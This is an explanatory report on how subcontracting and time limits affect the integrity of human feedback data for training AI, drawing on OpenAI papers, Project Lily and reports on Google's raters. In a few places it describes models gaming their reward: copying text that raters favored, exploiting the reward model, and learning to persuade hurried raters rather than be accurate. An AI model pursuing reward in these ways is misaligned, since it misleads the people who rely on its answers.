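# How subcontracting affects the quality and integrity of human feedback data for AI

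## How human feedback is collected and passed along

Human feedback data consists of the judgments, example answers and grading criteria that people produce for training or testing AI models. Chatbots get much of their manner from this data. A language model trained only on internet text continues whatever text it receives, which is often not what the user wanted. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025, revised September 2026) shows such a model completing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties. A model with further training, which relies heavily on human judgments, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

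Human feedback comes from raters, people who are paid to judge or write model answers. They go by many titles, such as labeler, annotator, prompt reviewer and expert. Developers usually buy their work from a vendor, a company that sells human feedback data or supplies the people who produce it. The vendor may rely on recruiters, work platforms and other contractors. Each company or person between the developer and the rater is a layer. The effect of these layers on the data is hard to establish, partly because most problems that occur in a long chain can also occur in a short one.

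### What raters produce

The simplest task is a comparison. The rater reads a prompt and two or more answers and marks the best one, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which doesn't allow ties, but trained only on which answer won. Lambert points out that a model can still learn from a well-judged pair when both answers are wrong. A collection of these comparisons is called preference data.

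Other raters write the replies the model should have given, and the developer trains the model to reproduce them word by word (supervised fine-tuning).

A rubric is a written list of criteria for grading answers. Lambert reprints one for a request for five obscure artifacts to include in a museum exhibit on ancient mysteries. Five of its ten items are hard rules, such as including exactly five artifacts, and the other five are looser principles, such as leaving out needless detail. A second model checks each answer against the rubric, and the resulting score can serve as the reward in training.

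Raters also grade trained models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had raters score responses from 1 to 7 for overall quality and answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether the model had made something up. The developer uses these grades to compare versions of a model, not to train them directly, so bad grades can hide a fault caused by bad training data. Ouyang and colleagues partly guarded against this by hiring a second group of raters who had produced none of the training data, though this group came from the same vendors.

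### From one comparison to a trained model

InstructGPT, though old, is still the clearest example of how a rater's choice affects a model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers to about 13,000 prompts. Raters then ranked four to nine model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking gives a comparison for every pair of answers, so four answers produce six comparisons and nine produce 36.

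The pairs train a reward model, a separate model that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns one number, a prediction of human approval. Nobody supplies the right numbers. The only evidence is the choices, so the training needs a rule that connects scores to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If answers A and B have the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

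$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1 and the formula gives about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that about 73 raters in 100 would pick A. Equal scores would give 50 in 100, and a difference of 3 would give about 95. Only the difference matters, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give about 73.

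Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the rater in this example picked A, as the reward model predicted, the gap between the scores widens a little. If the rater picked B, the gap narrows, and the correction is about 2.7 times as strong (0.73 against 0.27). This correction is the same whether the rater chose B because A contained a subtle mistake or because it was late and B was shorter.

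The last step needs no raters. The model answers about 31,000 more prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to where it started, because the reward model only roughly approximates human judgment, and hard enough optimization will find answers that it scores too highly. Raters preferred the answers of the resulting InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

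The formula assumes that every answer has a single score, whoever is judging, which matters a good deal for anyone who buys ratings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) objects that pooling many people's choices does not recover a neutral "human preference". The score depends on whose choices went in and how the training combined them. Yet in the standard recipe, each record that reaches the reward model contains only a prompt, a winning answer and a losing answer. A developer can store raters' names, credentials and timings separately and filter by them, if the vendor passes them on and they are true.

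### What developers still pay people for

Models have taken over part of this work. Lambert says a single human preference in 2026 costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a model's judgment costs less than a cent. He also says models now write better example answers than most people can supply at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. It is less clear whether models can replace people in comparing answers. Academic studies find that model-made preferences do about as well as human ones, but the leading developers still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. In testing, models do much of the scoring, but people still have to build the tests and establish the right answers.

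Work with rubrics and specialist tasks has grown alongside simple comparisons. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes rubrics written by experts, by models, and by the two together. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used models to write rubrics for medicine and science, with 7 to 20 weighted items per question, because human-written rubrics were scarce in those fields.

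Each criterion an expert writes can affect the grading of many answers. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a training run on 402 prompts, most for training and the rest for validation, with an average of 7.4 expert-curated yes-or-no criteria each. A Google model checked the answers against these criteria. The average rubric score in training rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then declined. Each training rubric was used to grade about forty answers, eight in each of five passes. An error in one criterion would therefore affect about forty grades, while a careless comparison spoils only one pair. Vague wording is also a problem. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) counts ambiguity among the properties of a rubric's text that affect training.

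Specialist work can be very different from choosing the better of two answers. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* profiles Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Tampa who writes tasks for the vendor Mercor after her day job. She might ask a model to write a fictional pupil's social history from interview notes, school records and a medical report. Another team reviews the model's answers, and a third adds further information. Her team has 40 contractors, and she estimates that the project has hundreds. She earns as much from twenty hours of this work as from forty hours of social work.

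### The chain behind Project Lily

Mercor also appears in a chain that became public in September 2026. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) reported for the technology site 404 Media that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and to rate and critique the replies. He worked from leaked internal documents, real prompts and an interview with someone who handles them. The Insider, a Russian news outlet, summarised his report and added that Mercor organises the work through a recruiting firm named Crossing Hurdles. This puts two companies between OpenAI and the rater, first Mercor and then Crossing Hurdles. They may not have equal influence on the rater, since a recruiter's influence can end on the day the rater starts.

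Mercor began as a marketplace that matched software engineers in India with American companies, according to Gazetteer SF, and later moved into what the industry calls human data. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Mercor hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025.

According to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*, a Project Lily rater first summarizes what the user was trying to do, then critiques several versions of the reply and rates them from one to seven. The aims include less flattery, fewer emojis and more restrained language. Raters flag obvious factual mistakes but do not otherwise grade accuracy, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*. The same article relays a single rater's complaint that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves. That rater also reported pay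 of over $50 an hour, so low pay would be a weak explanation if ratings on this project turned out to be poor.

The number of companies understates how many people handle the data. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a follow-up on OpenAI's contractors more generally, cites an internal document that puts some projects at more than ten thousand contractors. Some contractors only review others' work, and part of their job is to catch people who use AI. Several contractors have been fired for using it. Academic projects can have a similar structure on a smaller scale. For *Safe RLHF* (2023), every finished batch went from the crowdworkers to the data firm's quality-control team before it reached the researchers.

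### Why the distance could matter

A chain like this could make data worse in at least four ways. These are hypotheses that only evidence from actual projects can test.

The buyer cannot directly see how much effort raters make or who they are. OpenAI can see that a rater gave a reply a six, but it is much harder to know whether the rater thought for ten minutes or ten seconds, or is the same person who passed the interview. Economists would call this a principal–agent problem, in which one party pays for work that it cannot observe. The ratings are little help in detecting careless work or impostors, because honest raters often disagree and a single odd choice is not proof of either. Ouyang and colleagues found that their screened raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

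A chatbot's judgment costs less than a cent, while a human's sells for a dollar or more, so raters have an incentive to secretly submit a chatbot's judgments as their own. This saves them a lot of time, but the developer doesn't get the human judgments it ordered. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisier but less biased than model-made data.

Extra layers of subcontracting might make these problems worse if each company trusts the one below it without checking. But a vendor can also check workers more closely than a developer would. Mint reports that Mercor has an AI interview applicants by video and requires workers to install time-tracking software.

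Subcontractors also have to pass instructions down to raters and pass raters' questions back up. A manager two companies away from the person who wrote the guidelines may not know what they were for. When a rater finds a case that the guidelines do not cover, the question may go no further than someone who guesses the answer. This could explain the contradictory guidelines on Project Lily, but they could equally be the result of OpenAI repeatedly changing what it wanted. Sometimes the communication does work. *Safe RLHF* describes early talks with the annotation team in which the researchers learned that crowdworkers might struggle to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, so they wrote guides to help them.

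Companies in the chain that are paid by volume or work to a deadline also have a reason to favor full batches over careful ones. Lambert describes a typical preference-data contract as about six weeks of weekly deliveries, with a smaller one worth roughly $500,000. Buyers can expect to discard more of the early batches for poor quality. Raters paid by the hour don't personally gain by rushing, so on a project like Lily any pressure to rush would have to come through targets and supervisors.

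The fourth hypothesis concerns what intermediaries do when they discover bad data. A vendor that finds faked ratings in a batch can tell the client, replace the work at its own expense and perhaps lose the contract, or it can keep quiet. A recruiter faces a similar choice with the vendor. Lambert writes that data companies have repeatedly failed to deliver what they had contracted for until the customer threatened legal or financial action. That shows how far the two sides' interests can diverge, although failing to deliver data differs from knowingly passing on bad data. Vendors also have a reason to disclose fraud, which is to protect their reputation. Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion in November 2026, according to *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, by its chief executive, Foody (2026), and a company of that size has a great deal to lose if a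 large client catches it hiding fraud.

Poor pay, too little time to do the task properly, or raters' use of chatbots could each ruin ratings even if the developer had hired every rater itself. Bad data from a long chain of subcontractors is therefore weak evidence that subcontracting caused the problem. Better evidence would be a fault that direct contact would have prevented, such as a question that never reached the developer or a fraud that a vendor knew about and did not report.

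The harm to the model also depends on the kind of error. Raters who click without reading make random errors, which tend to cancel out over many ratings. If a thousand raters all submit the same chatbot's answers, the errors are systematic: they lean in the same direction, so collecting more data does not remove them.

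## Closer contact with raters at OpenAI, 2019–2022

Three OpenAI papers published between 2019 and 2022 provide the nearest thing to a before-and-after comparison of contact with raters. In the first project, the researchers bought ratings from a vendor and had little contact with the raters. In the two later projects, they trained the raters themselves and talked to them throughout. Outside firms supplied raters for all three, so the papers allow a comparison of more and less contact within subcontracting, but not of subcontracting with direct hiring.

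### Ratings through an interface, 2019

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. Scale AI, a data vendor, supplied the ratings through a software interface. The researchers' program sent a text with four possible summaries and received a number from 0 to 3 identifying the one a rater thought best. The researchers explained the task with short written instructions and about 100 examples they had judged themselves. The instructions for Reddit posts listed three features of a good summary and one of a bad summary, which was information that doesn't appear in the post.

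After 60,000 ratings, the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the original text. It did so 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles, though it usually skipped greetings and other preamble. Raters preferred these summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles, and they liked the first three sentences of the original text even better.

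Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate, and raters had instructions to penalize inaccuracy but none about copying. The researchers judged 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries from the model trained on rater feedback to be accurate, compared with 8 and 19 from a model trained only on human-written summaries. If so, the raters did what they were asked, and the instructions were at fault. But that doesn't explain why raters also preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. The second explanation is that checking for copied sentences is quick, so raters who judged mainly on that could work faster. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the raters were judging a different kind of quality from the one the model was meant to learn.

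They also measured the disagreement afterwards by having two authors answer 100 questions that raters had already answered. On Reddit posts, an author and a rater picked the same summary 38% of the time, while two authors did so 61% of the time. Guessing would give 25%. On a second task, picking the happiest continuation of a story, an author and a rater agreed 44% of the time and two authors 62%. These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives author–rater agreement as 46% for Reddit posts and 38% for stories, but the appendix lists those numbers as agreement between two raters, so the main text probably took them from the wrong row. If the appendix is right, raters agreed somewhat more with each other about Reddit summaries (46%) than with the authors (38%), as one would expect if they shared a standard of their own. However, the gap is only eight points, and the margins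 of error are two and five points. The sample also came from the model before its training on ratings, so it is weak evidence of how authors and raters would have judged the later, copied summaries.

The researchers blamed their own schedule for much of this. They retrained the reward model throughout the run, so they constantly needed new ratings. According to *OpenAI achieves 1M data points/week*, a marketing case study by Scale AI, OpenAI needed each rating in under 30 minutes and about 5,000 ratings an hour. This speed made quality control harder. Scale had to change its usual quality checks to keep up, and by the time these checks caught a poor rater, some of that person's ratings might already have gone into the reward model. Scale's customers did not see the details of how it tested raters and discarded bad work.

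An accident on the story task is better evidence that distance from raters matters. A programming error reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write what raters liked least. The instructions told raters to mark down sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. They suggest that something like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets a factory worker stop the production line, could have prevented the accident. Raters hired directly by OpenAI would also have needed a way to stop training. Still, raters can't report a serious problem through an interface that accepts only a number from 0 to 3.

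### Chat rooms and office hours, 2020

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, returned to Reddit posts a year later. They kept Scale and also recruited through Upwork, a freelancing platform, and Lionbridge, another labeling company. The way they worked with raters was very different:

- The researchers first judged many pairs of summaries themselves, hired a few raters to do the same, and discussed their disagreements. Only then did they write instructions for the larger group.
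- New raters went through paid training. For some pairs, they saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept raters who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough.
- During the project, raters could ask questions in a shared chat room or at office hours, and some had video calls with a researcher about points of disagreement. The researchers gave them regular feedback and fired the lowest performers.
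- Raters earned an hourly wage, however many comparisons they completed.

The hourly wage didn't remove all pressure to rush, because raters had to meet a minimum speed to get through training. Ziegler and colleagues don't report how Scale paid its freelancers, so hourly pay may not have been new.

Raters now agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more than researchers agreed with each other (73%). It would be wrong to set the 77% directly against the 38% of 2019, because raters now chose between two summaries instead of four, and guessing gives 50%. A rough correction is to ask how far agreement gets from guessing towards perfection. If $p$ is the agreement rate and $c$ is the rate from guessing, this is:

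$$\frac{p - c}{1 - c}$$

Guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1.

| Reddit summaries | Guessing | Rater and researcher | Two researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | 25% | 38% (corrected: 0.17) | 61% (corrected: 0.48) |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 50% | 77% (corrected: 0.54) | 73% (corrected: 0.46) |

On this measure, researchers agreed with each other about as much in 2020 as in 2019, while raters' agreement with researchers rose from far below that level to roughly match it. The correction is crude, and the 2020 figures leave out ties and cover only the subset of the data for which researchers had labeled the most pairs. The improvement remains with Stiennon and colleagues' estimate of 73% agreement between raters and researchers for the whole training set, which corrects to 0.46. It also remains with the 46% from the main text of the 2019 paper, which raises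 the earlier score to 0.28.

### What else changed

This improvement is weaker evidence for the value of contact than it seems, because contact was only one of many changes. The 2020 models had 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, up from 774 million. The researchers collected ratings in large batches, which left time to check them. They also redesigned the task so that raters had to write down what they understood from each summary before seeing the Reddit post. This made it harder to judge a summary only by looking for its sentences in the post.

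The starting point of the training also changed, and this matters most for the copying. In 2020 the researchers trained the model on human-written summaries before they used any ratings. Ziegler and colleagues had already tried this in 2019, with ratings from Scale, and whole-sentence copying fell from 71% to 6% on Reddit posts and from 98% to 30% on news articles. So this change could remove most of the copying without closer contact with raters. For 80% of Reddit posts, the raters still preferred the model that copied heavily to the one that copied less.

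A better test is how raters judged copied text in each project. In 2019, they preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to its human-written summary 97% of the time. In 2020, raters judged simple copying from Reddit posts poorly. That looks like a real change in how people judged, and the training may well have caused it. But Stiennon and colleagues had also removed posts whose human-written summaries were very short or very long, and kept only forums that a general reader could understand, so the human-written summaries may simply have been better than those in 2019.

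Even the extensively trained raters of 2020 preferred a news article's first three sentences to its human-written summary. When the researchers checked these judgments by hand, they generally agreed with the raters. This makes the 2019 result on news articles look less like raters cutting corners. Flaws in the reference summaries, which were originally bullet points, may partly explain it.

Closer contact explains the rise in agreement more convincingly than it explains the end of the copying. The researchers showed raters the answers they wanted, explained them, and kept the people who learned to give them, which very likely had some effect. But choosing the right raters may have mattered more than talking to them, and a vendor can choose raters without a chat room. The procedure also took thousands of hours of raters' time and a good deal of the researchers' own.

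### Screening for InstructGPT

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale. Candidates took a test with four parts:

- flagging sensitive text, scored by agreement with the researchers;
- ranking model answers, also scored by agreement with the researchers;
- writing replies to sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7;
- naming the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech.

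The researchers aimed for at least 75% agreement on the first two parts and an average grade of 6 on the third, but these were soft limits and the final choice was subjective. They kept the team small so they could communicate closely with people who did the work full-time.

The instructions changed during the project, and the researchers amended them when they were confusing or inconsistent, so shifting guidelines like those on Project Lily don't prove that there was a long subcontracting chain. The InstructGPT raters, however, could ask questions in a chat room they shared with the people who wrote the guidelines. The 19 raters who answered an anonymous survey generally said they enjoyed the task and appreciated the researchers' communication, but unhappy raters may not have replied.

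The second group of InstructGPT raters, who only evaluated finished models, took no screening test, but they agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened raters. These figures don't support the idea that screening made raters more consistent. They don't show that it made raters less consistent either, because the second group's comparisons may have been easier. The test also selected for agreement with researchers and sensitivity to harmful content, which need not make raters agree with each other.

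InstructGPT also shows that the number of intermediaries is a poor measure of researchers' distance from raters, because an intermediary can handle recruitment and pay without handling communication. OpenAI hired every rater through a freelancing platform or a vendor, but its researchers chose the raters, wrote their instructions and answered their questions.

### Whether raters should agree with researchers

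All three projects treat agreement with researchers as a sign of good data, a common practice. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the field, describes developers keeping only raters who agree closely with experts. This is sensible because raters who all use the same shortcut will agree with each other, so the shortcut can be found only by comparing their answers with what the developer wanted.

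Researchers are an unreliable standard for judging raters. In 2020 they disagreed with each other about a quarter of the time, so a rater who disagrees with one researcher may well agree with the next. Researchers who had discussed a comparison agreed about 95% of the time, but the agreement rate would rise whether discussion helped them notice mistakes or just made them settle on one person's view.

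Stiennon and colleagues also found that leaving out the raters who agreed least with others did not improve the reward model. This suggests that, beyond some basic level, a rater's agreement rate is a weak guide to the value of their data. It doesn't show that screening is useless, because these raters had already passed the training. Combining answers worked better: taking the most common choice of three raters increased agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. The project still mostly collected one rating per comparison, to cover more comparisons.

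A deeper objection concerns whose preferences the model learns. *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022), a critical essay on InstructGPT, argues that the researchers' onboarding and instructions "reinforce" the raters much as the raters' choices reinforce the model. Ouyang and colleagues largely concede this, writing that their models are aligned to the researchers' preferences as well as the raters', because the researchers wrote the instructions and settled the edge cases. This is fairly harmless when raters judge whether a summary leaves out the main point of a Reddit post, but much less so when people disagree about how a model should behave. In such cases, Stiennon and colleagues say, researchers' labels are probably not the right "gold standard", and they would rather include people from the groups that the technology affects. Close contact can remove a misunderstanding, but it can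 also pass on the researchers' own bias to every rater, causing a systematic error even though the raters agree closely with one another.

### Contact with raters in 2025 and 2026

A team of 40 is a poor guide to current practice, because some OpenAI projects now reportedly involve more than ten thousand contractors.

The clearest recent example of a developer with its own raters is xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. Its data annotation team had about 1,500 people until September 2025, when the company laid off at least 500 of them, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*. The Decoder reported that staff had to take skills tests just before the cuts, and that xAI planned to expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold. That plan may not have lasted, because Miller (2026) reported a pause in hiring specialists in *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for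 Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure*, though this source is weaker.

OpenAI appears to use both vendors and direct hiring. In June 2025 it was ending its work with Scale and relying more on other vendors, including Mercor, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025). For Project Mercury, which uses finance experts, The Deep View quotes an outside executive who sees OpenAI hiring experts directly instead of using vendors, but it adds that others disagree. For another project, in which contractors upload real work from their jobs, OpenAI went through the data firm Handshake AI, according to eWeek's *Inside OpenAI’s New Experiment*, which cites WIRED.

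Some vendors advertise careful selection instead. Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, but it hires so many people that the vetted pool is still large. The acceptance rate also doesn't show whether raters can contact the client with questions.

Intermediaries remain common at other large companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia use at least 30 between them for data work, according to a count by the Dutch research group SOMO cited in *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026). Arends also interviewed a Kenyan worker at Sama, an outsourcing firm that supplied trainers for Meta's AI systems. The worker said that, alongside Sama's tracking system, Meta ran its own, which recorded everything from productivity to bathroom breaks. A developer can evidently monitor raters closely through a vendor without giving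 them anyone to talk to.

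## Time limits for Google's AI raters

Google buys ratings of its chatbot Gemini from GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm owned by the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that about 1,400 raters worked on the contract in May 2025, down from 1,800 in January. GlobalLogic hires some raters itself and gets others from staffing agencies, so there are one or two companies between Google and each rater. Pay starts at $16 an hour, or $20 for "super raters", who usually have a master's degree or a doctorate. Agency staff earn about two-thirds as much as the raters GlobalLogic hires itself.

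In September 2025, the Guardian reported that GlobalLogic's raters were at first told that quality mattered more than quantity, but that their time for each task later fell to about ten minutes. They also had to judge answers on subjects they did not know. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, includes an account from a rater who worked through Digitive, a staffing firm for GlobalLogic. She described checking facts all day with five minutes for each task.

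Google's AI raters have had to rate answers on unfamiliar subjects since at least December 2024. Until then, they could skip a prompt if they lacked the expertise to judge it, for example in coding or mathematics. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relays a TechCrunch report on internal guidelines, reports that the new rule told raters to judge the parts they understood and add a note that they didn't know the subject. They could still skip prompts that were missing much of the information or contained harmful content that required a consent form. The new rule probably made short time limits more damaging, because people need longer to check an answer about a subject they don't know.

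### Replies from Google and GlobalLogic

Google told Engadget that the new rule would not necessarily make Gemini less accurate, because raters without expertise can still give useful feedback on things like formatting. It also said that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help it measure, in aggregate, how well its systems work. Google told The Nation, which published Fraizer's article, that Hitachi employs the raters and is responsible for their working conditions. Google did not address time limits in either statement. GlobalLogic declined to comment for The Nation's article.

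Even if the ratings only measure Gemini's performance, rushed ratings could hide its mistakes. Some GlobalLogic staff also did more than rate responses. Ricardo Levario, one of the first 25 super raters, told Fraizer that he often rewrote AI responses or drafted detailed instructions used to train Google's products. Google's statement covers ratings and doesn't rule out training on this other work.

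### The union survey

AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The two organizations tested the questionnaire on union members, then posted it on social media and shared it through worker networks. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize.

Of these workers, 69% had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of that group said the estimate was often too short to do the task accurately. That is at least about 55 people, or a little over a third of everyone surveyed. The report gives no separate figure for GlobalLogic.

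The survey can't show how common the problem is among raters in general. People with a complaint are more likely to answer a questionnaire that reaches them through a union or a network of fellow workers, and the union was trying to organize GlobalLogic's raters at the time. Fear of retaliation may have kept some unhappy workers from responding, but nobody knows whether that balances the sample. Some of the headline figures are also easy to misread. For example, the 87% who "regularly" get tasks they aren't trained for include 37% who chose "sometimes", defined as at least once a month.

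The survey records what workers think about their accuracy but doesn't measure their ratings. The interviews and press reports also lack measurements, and none compares ratings from before and after a cut in time.

More than 60% of the workers surveyed skip tasks or pass them up to someone else at least once in a while because the estimated time is too short, and 33% do so frequently every week. This may protect the data, since a skipped task produces no bad rating. But if the next rater has the same five minutes, raters may keep passing on the hardest tasks until someone is willing to guess.

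### Judging without time to check

Suppose a rater has ten minutes to compare two 400-word answers. Reading both at 240 words a minute takes a little over three minutes. If looking up a fact takes three minutes, the rater has time to check two. If one answer makes ten factual claims and one is false, a rater who checks two of the ten at random has a 20% chance of finding the false one. With a five-minute limit, the rater has no time to check any. These numbers are invented, but real raters face the same problem whenever reading uses up most of their time.

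A rater who cannot check the claims still has to choose an answer, and will probably rely on qualities that are visible from reading alone, such as fluency, thoroughness and confidence. These are reasonable clues to accuracy when a person wrote the text, because people who know a subject tend to write about it more fluently and at greater length. They are worse clues when a chatbot wrote it, because a chatbot can write just as fluently when it is wrong. Hurried raters are also likely to rely on the same clues as one another, so their errors are systematic, and a model trained on their ratings may learn to persuade them rather than to be accurate.

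Payment rules can make this worse. A worker at Telus, another vendor that supplies Google with raters, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about having five minutes to decide whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even if the video lasted three hours. Time beyond the five minutes was unpaid. If a task pays for $L$ minutes at an hourly wage of $w$ but takes $t$ minutes, the rater really earns

$$w \times \frac{L}{t}$$

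per hour. At $14 an hour, which is what some Telus raters earn, a five-minute task pays about $1.17. A rater who spends ten minutes on it earns $7 an hour, below the federal minimum wage of $7.25. Checking properly therefore costs the rater money.

Another shortcut is to let a chatbot do the checking. Andrew Lauzon, a super rater at GlobalLogic and a member of the union, said in a video interview that raters who didn't know something were told to "just ask Gemini, be done in five minutes and move on". If Gemini got a fact wrong in the original answer, it may well get the same fact wrong when a rater asks. By Lauzon's account, the instruction came from management, so a check for dishonest raters would miss the problem.

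*JudgmentBench* (2026) had people judge texts that the researchers had deliberately made better or worse, either by comparing two texts or by grading them against a rubric written by experts. Comparisons took a median of 1.92 minutes and rubric grading took 4.73, yet comparisons were better at identifying the higher-quality text. About 66% of the comparisons' advantage over guessing was associated with text length. But the better texts were usually longer, so raters who favored length could have been responding to real quality. Google's raters can't assume that longer answers are better, since a longer chatbot answer may just contain more unchecked claims.

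### What extra time does to accuracy

Experiments on other labeling tasks have had mixed results. Lim, Larson and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, recruited 30 people to identify dog breeds in 250 photographs. Everyone first studied examples and had to identify at least 27 of 30 dogs correctly without a time limit. The researchers then randomly split them into three groups of ten, which saw each photograph for 0.1, 1 or 2.5 seconds. Participants could then take as long as they liked to choose a breed.

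The table gives average accuracy when two easily confused terrier breeds are counted as one. It also shows the results when the researchers repeatedly drew three people from a group and kept only the photographs on which a large enough majority of the three agreed.

| Viewing time | Average accuracy | Photographs kept | Accuracy on those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 88.3% | 161 of 250 | 99.6% |
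| 1 second | 97.8% | 212 of 250 | 99.95% |
| 2.5 seconds | 96.0% | 203 of 250 | 100% |

More time helped a great deal up to one second and not at all after that. Lim and colleagues suggest that boredom may explain the slight drop at 2.5 seconds, though with ten people in each group it could also be chance. Part of the improvement in the last column comes from discarding the photographs that people found hard, which at a tenth of a second meant more than a third of the photographs. A developer that did the same with chatbot answers would have clean ratings, but mostly of easy questions.

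Time limits can even improve judgments of text. In *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016) asked crowdworkers whether documents were relevant to a topic and compared their answers with editors' answers. Workers with a time limit did better than those without one, and results were best with 25 to 30 seconds per document. But readers can often tell what a document is about by skimming it, which doesn't help them check whether its claims are true.

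*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022) comes closer to the raters' problem. Judges in its pilot had 60 seconds to answer a question about a passage, sometimes with written arguments to help them. After several complained that they couldn't read the arguments in time, the researchers raised the limit to 90 seconds for half of the questions in the next round. Accuracy rose very slightly. In a third round, they compared 90 seconds with 120. Extra time helped most when judges had only the passage and had to find the evidence themselves.

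This is a reason for caution about the union survey, because workers who really are rushed can still misjudge how much accuracy they are losing. The reason is limited, though, because an extra 30 seconds may be too little to make a difference, while a rater whose limit rises from five minutes to fifteen could look up several facts.

The benefit of time also varies between items in the same job. *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (2015) analyzed how long workers took to match names in a text to the right entry in a database. Those who took longer did better on some names, worse on others and about the same on the rest. Time could matter for "Southern Avenue", for example, because the name is ambiguous enough that a worker might need to open the linked page and read it. This fits the idea that time is most useful when the rater has to look something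 up.

However, these are correlations, and people often take longer because they are confused. Lim and colleagues reanalyzed an older image-labeling project with 2,571 workers and no time limit. They found that 2,425 workers spent longer, on average, on the images they got wrong than on those they got right, while only 118 did the opposite. So although speed can be a warning sign when vendors check a rater's work, they can't assume that a slow rater was careful.

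None of these experiments varied the pay or had people check a chatbot's claims. GlobalLogic's time limits probably did little harm to judgments of tone or formatting and more to judgments of accuracy, particularly on subjects the rater didn't know. Google could test this by giving raters five, ten or thirty minutes to rate the same answers and comparing their ratings with those of specialists with no time limit.

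### Reasons to set a limit

A buyer who pays by the hour has to trust that slow raters are working, and Lim and colleagues point out that paying for time gives people a reason to exaggerate it. Flat rates based on estimated times can also be wrong. In one earlier project the buyers paid 168% more than they would have based on actual working times, and in another they paid 16% less than the minimum wage they were aiming for. A time limit makes the buyer's costs and the worker's earnings more predictable. Some workers also dislike having too much time. Four of the ten people in the 2.5-second group complained that the task was too slow.

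But Lim and colleagues also say that a task must not expire without payment, and that buyers should run trials to find a suitable limit. A former worker at Outlier, a platform that belongs to Scale AI, however, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that anyone who went over a one-hour maximum lost the task and all the pay for it. On other projects, workers were supposed to average five minutes per task, even when a task involved reading, grading and commenting on something as long as an essay.

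A single time limit for every item also suits work poorly when items vary in difficulty. Content moderators in Kenya describe this problem in AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* (2026). One, under the pseudonym Lawrence, said that his employer expected both more tasks per hour and greater accuracy. Another, Aman, who comes from Ethiopia's Tigray region, had to make instant yes-or-no decisions about posts on the war there, though it was often unclear whether a post was hate speech or news. Moderators could lose their bonuses if their scores were low. AlgorithmWatch collected these recollections from a few people, whom it reached directly and through a survey in private messaging groups. Their job was also different from rating chatbots. They decided whether posts broke a platform's rules, so their accounts are weak evidence of how accurate chatbot ratings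 are.

### Who sets the pace

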